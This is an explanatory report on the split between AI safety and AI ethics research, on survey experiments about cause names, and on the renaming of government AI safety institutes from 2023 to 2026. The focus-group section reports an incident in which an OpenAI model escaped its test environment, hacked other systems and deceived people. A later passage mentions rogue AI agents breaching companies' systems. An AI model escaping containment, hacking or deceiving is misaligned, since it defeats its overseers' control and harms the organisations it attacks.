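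Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' abstracts are. They used a program to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the similarity between the fields for each year. This average rose over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. The researchers caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Both fields have also turned to language models in recent years, which might make their abstracts more similar even if their questions hadn't changed.

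The categories depend on the judgement of one person, who also co-wrote an argument for building bridges between the two communities. Nobody else coded the same papers, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed. Broad categories such as "weak governance" also make overlap easy to find.

The choice of conferences probably had the opposite effect, making ethics research look further from safety than it is by leaving out the more technical ethics papers. FAccT and AIES publish a lot on law, participation and accountability, while almost half of the ethics papers at two of the biggest machine-learning conferences are about privacy, according to Silva.

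### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the other field:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit it. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often ends in personal attacks.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the differences and getting on with the work. It avoids rows and leaves each side's caricature of the other intact.
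- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing conferences or committees while dividing up the work, so that one group handles fairness and the other alignment. Outsiders see a united front, but problems that fall between the groups may go to nobody.
- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while working together on shared problems.

They recommend bridging only for research problems. They don't claim that the two communities or their philosophies can or should merge, and they accept that confrontation is sometimes better than a compromise that helps companies look responsible. A political coalition may need only coexistence, since its members just have to act together on something.

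For the revised version, a language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengagement. Of the other 163, it classified 72 as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were more often confrontational than safety papers, which more often fell under coexistence or bridging.

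The 95.4% disengagement figure is not very alarming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper could be counted as disengaged simply because it never mentions the other field. A researcher with eight pages to describe a new way of detecting mislabelled data has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Only 32 papers, under 1% of the total, are confrontational, so open hostility is much rarer in research papers than the public quarrel would suggest.

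### Why people can stay apart as their subjects converge

The two main studies measured different things, so they may not disagree even though one stresses separation and the other overlap. For example, two researchers might both use sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts inside a neural network. One works at an AI company and looks for signs of deception, while the other works at a university and looks for racial bias. Their abstracts would have much in common, so a study of topics would put them close together. But if they have different employers, friends and favourite conferences, they may never write a paper together, and a study of co-authors would put them far apart.

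Researchers can also change topics faster than they change collaborators. Someone can take up language models within a few months but will probably go on writing papers with former supervisors and classmates for years. If the fields are converging, collaboration may follow later, or it may never follow, because people can use each other's results without working together. Neither study counted citations, which would show some of that use.

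### Whether the words keep people apart

None of this shows that the labels "safety" and "ethics" caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller defined their groups by the words people used, so they found that people who use the same words tend to write together. That would happen whether the labels put people off or people first divided by training, employer or subject and then picked up the vocabulary around them. A keyword study of heart surgeons and skin doctors would presumably find high homophily too, and we would attribute it to their different specialties rather than their labels.

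Different funding sources are one rival explanation for the separation between the two communities. bradleclerc estimates that outside funders gave AI safety research $110–130 million in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving. Ethics research relied on universities, governments and progressive foundations. Ten of these foundations announced a $500 million programme in October 2025. A proposal to use safety researchers' tools to look for racial bias inside a model might strike safety funders as too political and ethics funders as too technical.

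This is plausible, but the blog post goes too far in concluding that hardly anyone does both. Half of the repeat authors have used both vocabularies, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers that study bias with autoencoders, the family of tools that includes sparse autoencoders. Funding could also be a result of the division, since a foundation can only support groups that apply to it.

Isolating the label's effect would require changing the label while keeping the work the same. Organisers could invite researchers to the same project, randomly describing it as safety in some invitations and ethics in others, and compare who accepts. A weaker test would be to follow people who already study the same problem and see whether those who share a label are more likely to become co-authors.

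### An association with both names

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name, an attempt at frame bridging that lets each side keep its own word. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists 2024 as its founding year and Stuart Russell, who helped to popularise "alignment", as its president. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, the association wants both "provably safe and ethical AI" and enforceable rules that go beyond company self-regulation.

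IASEAI held its first conference in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris and ended it with a ten-point call to action, as Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reported. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* lists Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Margaret Mitchell among the speakers. Mitchell had been one of the sharpest critics of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. The institute gave IASEAI $1.85 million in February 2025 and another $1.95 million in July 2026.

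Mitchell's presence suggests that a joint name and a different host can bring together people the pause letter drove apart. But giving a talk is a small commitment, and Russell's reputation may have attracted speakers more than the name did. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since become an affiliate, which is a more lasting tie. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at the second conference, in 2026, but didn't give a breakdown by field.

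The association is too new to have affected the co-authorship figures, which end in 2025. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) appeared in its proceedings in July 2026. Among other changes, the paper proposes joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, and tests that check a model for both jailbreaks and unfair treatment of groups. Roytburg and Miller had noticed that even this association's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

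## Which words the public responds to

Survey researchers have tested how the public responds to different names for the same cause, or for similar causes, by assigning the names at random and comparing people's answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the wording. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers would work together more if their projects had different names. There are few experiments on the public's response to names for AI causes, and most are recent, so the longer record on "global warming" and "climate change" is also useful.

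### "AI safety" and "longtermism"

Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, ran three pilot studies of causes and names associated with that movement. In one, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes without their names. For each cause, each person was randomly assigned a moderate description or a more controversial one. The moderate description for AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction.

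People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of possible digital minds. But people liked the two descriptions of pandemic preparedness equally, even though one mentioned the destruction of humanity, so alarming language doesn't put people off every cause. Covid-19 may have made that warning sound less far-fetched. The two AI descriptions differed in several ways, including that only the moderate one mentioned regulation, so the study can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction".

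In another study, Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 Americans into three roughly equal groups. One group rated names alone, one rated descriptions alone and one rated both, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Among the names rated alone, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well, "existential security" did poorly and "longtermism" did worst.

In the British study, about 1,200 adults rated names and descriptions together. "AI safety" had an average score of 6.00. Rethink Priorities also estimated how likely a person would be to rate one item above another, where 50% means no overall preference:

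| Item | Average score (1–7) | Chance that a person rates "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"Pandemic preparedness" was about as popular as "AI safety", while "effective altruism" and "climate change action" scored close to "effective giving". Longtermists put much of their effort into AI and pandemics, so the public seems to like what they work on far more than longtermism itself. But every participant rated all the items and may have compared them, so someone who came across the word "longtermism" by itself might be less negative about it.

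Democrats liked every cause in the eight-cause study more than Republicans did, and the gap was widest for climate change. Longtermism was somewhat less unpopular among younger people. The samples were too small to detect modest differences between groups like these.

The results were also hard to guess. Rethink Priorities asked users of Manifold, a forecasting site, six questions about them, and the users got four wrong. They gave a 72% chance that the British would prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety".

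### What a description adds

Most of the names in the three-group study scored much lower alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. Someone who has never heard of "existential security" has little to like or dislike, but a description that mentions pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology gives them a reason to care. "Effective giving" scored about as well without a description, presumably because people could guess what it meant, but it lost its lead when the other names had descriptions.

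A ranking of names shown without explanation mixes how easily people understand a name with how much they like what it stands for. An obscure label may do better as the public learns what it means.

Longtermism did badly whether it was presented by name, by description or by both, so a new name for the same idea would probably not have made it popular. The description was about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and it mentioned no specific danger. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may also distrust an "ism".

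### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, reported an experiment with 2,261 Americans. In 2009 they asked people whether the phenomenon had been happening, using one of the two names. These are the shares who thought it had, or leaned that way:

| | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
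| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |

The share of Republicans who said the phenomenon was real was 16 points higher when the survey called it "climate change" instead of "global warming". The wording made almost no difference among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 43 points to 26. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to refute "warming" but not "change", and that "global warming" more strongly implies that people are to blame. They also searched the websites of 26 think tanks. Most of the conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while most of the liberal ones did the reverse.

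The two questions differed in more than the name. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up", and the other whether it had been "changing". A person can believe without contradiction that temperatures change but are not rising, so part of the 16-point difference may come from what was asked rather than from the name. The sample was also 90% white and did not represent the country, so the percentages are less reliable than the difference between the two versions.

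In another American experiment, published the same year, researchers asked people how serious a problem "global warming" or "climate change" was. The sample as a whole rated the two as equally serious, as did people in 31 European countries. But Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious and Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious, so no single term would have been the better choice for campaigners to use with both parties.

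The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) cites a review which found that these differences had faded, and that most people in both parties now tend to express concern about both terms. The results of experiments on AI labels may go out of date in the same way.

### "Crisis", "emergency" and "justice"

Around 2019, some activists and newspapers adopted stronger terms for climate change to convey urgency. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) tested five terms on 5,137 Americans, each of whom saw only one. According to Grist, about 70% were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65% about "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice".

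Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think familiarity largely explains this, because people were less likely to express concern about a term they did not know. Only a third had heard of "climate justice". In a separate survey of 1,011 Americans, the share was about the same, but about half supported its goals after reading an explanation. The name "existential security" was also less popular than what it stood for.

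"Climate justice" generally got the lowest ratings within each party, but 71% of Democrats were concerned about it, compared with only 23% of Republicans. The 48-point gap suggests that the term divides the parties, although much of the gap may come from their disagreement about climate itself. In 2009, they were 43 points apart on whether "global warming" was happening, a question that did not involve the word "justice".

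The terms had less effect on what people were willing to do. Support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat varied little between terms, though both were lowest for "climate justice". In 2021 Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart showed people tweets from news organisations that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", as Green Matters reported. The stronger terms did not change how people felt about the problem, which policies they backed or whether they thought acting on it would help. In one case, "climate emergency" made the news organisation seem slightly less trustworthy.

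The 2024 preprint *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* covers ten terms across two experiments, one of which was run in 63 countries. Most of the 6,132 participants were willing to act, and the wording made no difference. A name appears to affect people's first impression of a cause more than what they will do for it.

### Ethics with and without an attack on safety

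A Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 Americans, run between February and April 2025, came close to testing safety against ethics. About half the respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. Average agreement was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for one in favour of speeding up AI development.

The survey also included a small experiment in which people read one of two statements. One expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and it averaged 1.4. The other contrasted these problems with more speculative dangers, and it averaged 1.0. Even people who agreed with the second statement tended to agree that AI poses significant danger. Most of the public apparently doesn't see the two kinds of concern as rivals, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction did not reliably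 make people care less about immediate harms. Dismissing catastrophic risk may lose ethicists some support for their own cause.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes larger experiments on the vocabulary of AI ethics, with 7,867 American adults across three surveys. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of several short messages or none. Three messages appealed to fairness, rights or justice but otherwise made nearly the same case: companies put profits above the public interest, Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most, and people should demand accountability.

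The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to use real examples of harm to communities, because these help people see AI regulation as a matter of social justice. The surveys ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so many participants had probably never used a chatbot. All three messages also mentioned race and income, so the surveys don't show how people would respond to the words "fairness", "rights" and "justice" without those mentions.

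### Extinction, jobs and children

In 2023, 59% of Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some who rejected the claim about extinction still wanted precautions against other harms. A statement without the comparison might have won some of them over, but the survey did not test one.

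Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared extinction with other themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four of these messages at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

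This method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works, because respondents have to choose a best and a worst even if all four are persuasive or none is. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the overall score for mental health. Focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme, because people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

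Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms and then press for measures, such as safety testing and outside audits, that could also prevent catastrophes. They doubt that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a book on superintelligence, can move most people. Harvard hosted a talk and debate about the book in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them.

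People who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are unusually receptive, and there was no comparison group. Still, a long discussion may persuade people when a single sentence would not.

### When an incident did more than a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script as they listened. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

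For August, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. People on both sides now found future catastrophes plausible. The account alone may not explain this change, because different people took part in each round and the researchers changed other parts of the script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. They did not run an experiment that gave both scripts to random groups in the same week.

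Participants in July supported all six policies presented, including incident reports and a "kill switch" for companies' systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. The wording of a campaign's proposed remedy may matter more to them than the campaign's name.

### Popular names and willing partners

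Experiments that randomly assign people to see different names can show that a name makes the public like a cause more, worry about it more or support a policy. But the leaders of unions, churches, charities and research groups decide whether to build a coalition, and they have to consider who else is involved, what their members and funders will accept, and whether they would have to give up demands of their own. The Stochastic Parrots researchers, for example, rejected the pause letter partly because they distrusted its organisers.

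Public opinion can still indirectly affect whether organisations join a coalition, since a union risks less by joining a campaign its members like. Rethink Priorities plans more realistic tests, in which people see an advertisement with one randomly chosen name and can sign up to a mailing list. The same approach would be hard to use on organisations because there are too few of them for reliable comparisons. Their leaders also talk to each other, so they would soon notice that the same coalition had invited them under different names. Even a successful test would measure only who joined, not whether the coalition survived its first disagreement over what to demand.

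## "Safety" in government: summits and institutes, 2023 to 2026

The term "AI safety" is popular with the British public, but the British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025. The American government did the same four months later. Both governments had announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international "AI Safety Summit". By the end of 2025 the word had also disappeared from the names of the summits and the international network of institutes. The institutes' testing changed less than their names. In 2026 the American government, which had dismissed talk of safety, began to control the release of new AI models on security grounds.

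### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They focused on "frontier" AI, mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. They were most worried about hacking and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or problems of control. They also called fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but left them largely to existing international bodies.

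Computer Weekly reported that Sunak thought nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the summit should deal with it because the consequences would be so serious.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent him an open letter coordinated by the British Trades Union Congress (TUC) and two digital-rights groups. The signatories called the event "a missed opportunity" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023). In a passage reproduced by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, they objected to a "closed-door event" about remote risks when many people already felt AI's harms "in the here and now". Kate Bell of the TUC pointed out that AI was already helping to decide who got hired and fired.

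Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, had said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small. The size of the venue doesn't explain who was on the guest list. Some critics of the industry did attend, including the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York.

The unions objected to the decision to apply the word "safety" mainly to frontier models, and to the organisers' choice of guests. The word could have included the unions, which have campaigned for safety at work since the nineteenth century.

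### Harris's wider definition

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. But she asked whether AI was not also "existential" for a pensioner who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with fake explicit photographs, or the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She asked the same about a democracy flooded with false information. She proposed that AI safety should address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

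Harris redefined safety deliberately. A White House official briefing reporters listed "Defining AI Safety" first among the speech's goals (The American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris was broadening "safety" to include the concerns of people who had felt left out. In the same speech, she announced a US AI Safety Institute.

The British government had a similarly broad definition on paper. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms to individuals. The new institute would test four things:

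- whether a model could help people to commit crimes or make weapons
- its effects on society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- how easily attackers could break its safeguards
- whether people might lose control of it

The institute covered a narrower range of systems. It would test the most advanced models, and specialised systems only if they had high potential for harm. An ordinary program for sorting job applications would probably have fallen outside its scope, however unfair it was. The institute was also not a regulator, and it relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

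### The argument over breadth in 2024

By March 2024, the American institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, as Albergotti (2024) reported in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. That month, a committee that advised the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should cover. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some people now treated that as a safety issue too.

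Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to name the specific thing that worried them, such as deepfakes. One person at the panel feared that if "safety" covered content moderation and other disputed subjects as well as biological weapons, conservatives would come to hear it as "woke AI". Albergotti shared this worry and compared AI safety with workplace safety, noting that the American agency that protects workers from injury does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or reduce carbon emissions.

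Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, defended the broad meaning of "safety". She thought the word had always been broad and that the British were trying to narrow it. She argued that making AI safe includes protecting rights and democracy, because unchecked technology serves power and profit at their expense. She also thought the subjects Harris had added could unite people, because both Republicans and Democrats worry about teenagers' mental health and fraud against the elderly.

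The history of the word "safety" doesn't fully support either side. Researchers who studied bias had mostly called their subject fairness or ethics. But if Krueger's account is right, people worried about extinction had chosen "safety" partly because it also covered ordinary accidents. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were now broadening every such term to stop work on preventing extinction. He offered no evidence for this motive in the article. Harris had called existential threats profound and said they needed global action.

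The Environmental Protection Agency handles air, water and pesticides under one name, so Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety isn't decisive either. But the agency works under separate laws with their own standards. Congress had passed no such law for the AI Safety Institute, so a new president could redefine its job, much as Trump later abolished the federal environmental justice offices.

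### From Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its name and was called the AI Seoul Summit. Its hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety as themes. Sixteen companies still promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and governments agreed to cooperate on "AI safety science".

France named the next meeting, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The organisers wanted practical results on a wider range of subjects, including work, culture and AI in the public interest, and they put safety under the heading of trust. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain complained that the statement gave too little practical detail on global governance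 and did not deal adequately with national security.

In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, under the themes of people, planet and progress. India presented the new title as a shift towards measurable benefits, particularly for developing countries.

The later summit titles allowed for subjects that unions had found missing at Bletchley, but also for investment deals and national sales pitches, and people worried about advanced AI now felt neglected. After Paris, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained of a "missed opportunity", the same words the unions had used in 2023. Countries at Bletchley had also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Although the summits dropped "safety" from their titles, this report, led by Yoshua Bengio, later became the International AI Safety Report.

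### Britain's change to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

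Kyle justified the new name as a better description of the work. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other government programmes dealt with bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said the institute had worked on security from the start.

That was only partly true. The institute's written remit included bias and discrimination, and in early 2024 it published examples of biased outputs along with its work on misuse. In that period Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced a research director for "societal impacts". Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change" was more accurate, because the institute kept most of the subjects it had studied, including loss of control. He reminded Parliament that future risks might come "from the models themselves".

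The institute has since done more on that subject, launching a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners in July 2025. It also kept studying some effects on society, such as whether chatbots can change people's political views and how much users depend on them emotionally. In February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to reach 50 or 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The government had given its predecessor, a taskforce set up in 2023, an initial £100 million. The institute's growth suggests that it has not lost its original purpose, although the government might also have funded that growth because it liked a new one.

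Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those who objected to the change of direction, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory, warning that putting frontier models into military systems could itself endanger national security because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

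The government may also have timed the renaming to please Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely resembled an American call not to be "risk-averse" about AI. The evidence is circumstantial, but the government had no obvious need to rule out work on "freedom of speech" if it only wanted a more accurate name. That subject was missing from the 2023 remit, and American conservatives often complain about it.

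### America's "standards and innovation"

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, the US standards agency, which housed the AI Safety Institute, removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted in the institute's research partners, and asked them instead to help reduce "ideological bias". Bias stayed on the American agenda, but the word now meant political slant in a chatbot's answers rather than unequal treatment of Black defendants or women applying for jobs.

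On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). That evening he told guests at a gala that he wanted a place where people would go "voluntarily" for standards (Washington AI Network, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

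CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security, focusing on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained two competitive tasks: comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The published work mostly supports Carson's view, since the technical testing continued, although competition with China became much more prominent. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development, but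 did not report on bias or privacy. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on cost, security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's claims.

The American institute had always been small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, so it could not have done much about privacy or workforce skills even while they were in its mandate. When the institute was renamed, people who cared about those subjects lost a stated commitment more than any actual work.

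### The network, and the topics that survived

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as coordinator.

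In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government explained that the network's priorities had evolved and that measurement had to keep pace with the technology. It gave no reason for dropping "safety", but the network's largest member had stopped using the word, and all ten could presumably accept "measurement", which leaves the purpose of measuring models open. The network has continued to work out good practice for testing models, including at a later meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

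A comparison of four official texts shows what lost its place. The last column covers an order that President Trump signed in June 2026.

| Topic | UK remit, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
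| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other programmes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fraud | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned | Prosecution only |

Loss of control, the worry that had done most to bring "safety" into government, remained on the agenda in Britain but not in the American texts. Both institutes dropped two of Harris's four examples, the faulty health algorithm and the biased face recognition. Britain still addressed images made to abuse people, as a matter of crime, and the United States still addressed disinformation, mainly as foreign influence.

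### Control of new models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had let the American institute test their models before release since 2024. Many other leading companies agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Pre-release testing had become a more urgent question in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to only a few partners.

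On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
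3. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The arrangement was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

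Within weeks, the government went much further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

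In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Testing how well a model can hack does not show whether it will hack unprompted, and the second question is closer to what specialists mean by AI safety.

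The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute depends on American companies for access to their models. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

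Critics with different politics gave the system the same name. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called it voluntary "in name only". A commentator for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had predicted in early June that approval would become compulsory, and considered the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proof that it had.

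### What "security" allowed

The label "security" let the administration restrict new models, as protection against hackers, without admitting that it had changed its mind about safety. This was politically useful because Trump had promised to free AI companies from regulation and Lutnick had mocked rules made in the name of national security. A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* read the order as a fairly major win for officials worried about safety and a loss for those who wanted AI to develop faster.

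The word also brought in different institutions. The standards agency that houses CAISI had made the first testing agreements, but the new order made it only one of several bodies to be consulted and had the NSA decide which models counted. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, a new policy image came with a new venue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director oversees both the standard and its application, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends independent assessors with security clearance and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

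A good reason for secrecy here is that a published test of hacking skills might help hackers. But secrecy also keeps citizens and most employees of AI companies from knowing how the government judges a model. The bias tests of 2018 worked largely because Buolamwini and Gebru published each company's error rates. Critics can't use classified results to shame a company or the NSA publicly.

Security law also let officials act quickly and without Congress. In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argues that the order continues Trump's habit of governing through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. Such discretion can be abused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials acted more to punish Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude, than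 out of fear of its model. No public evidence settles this, and it is hard to rule out because officials published no criteria.

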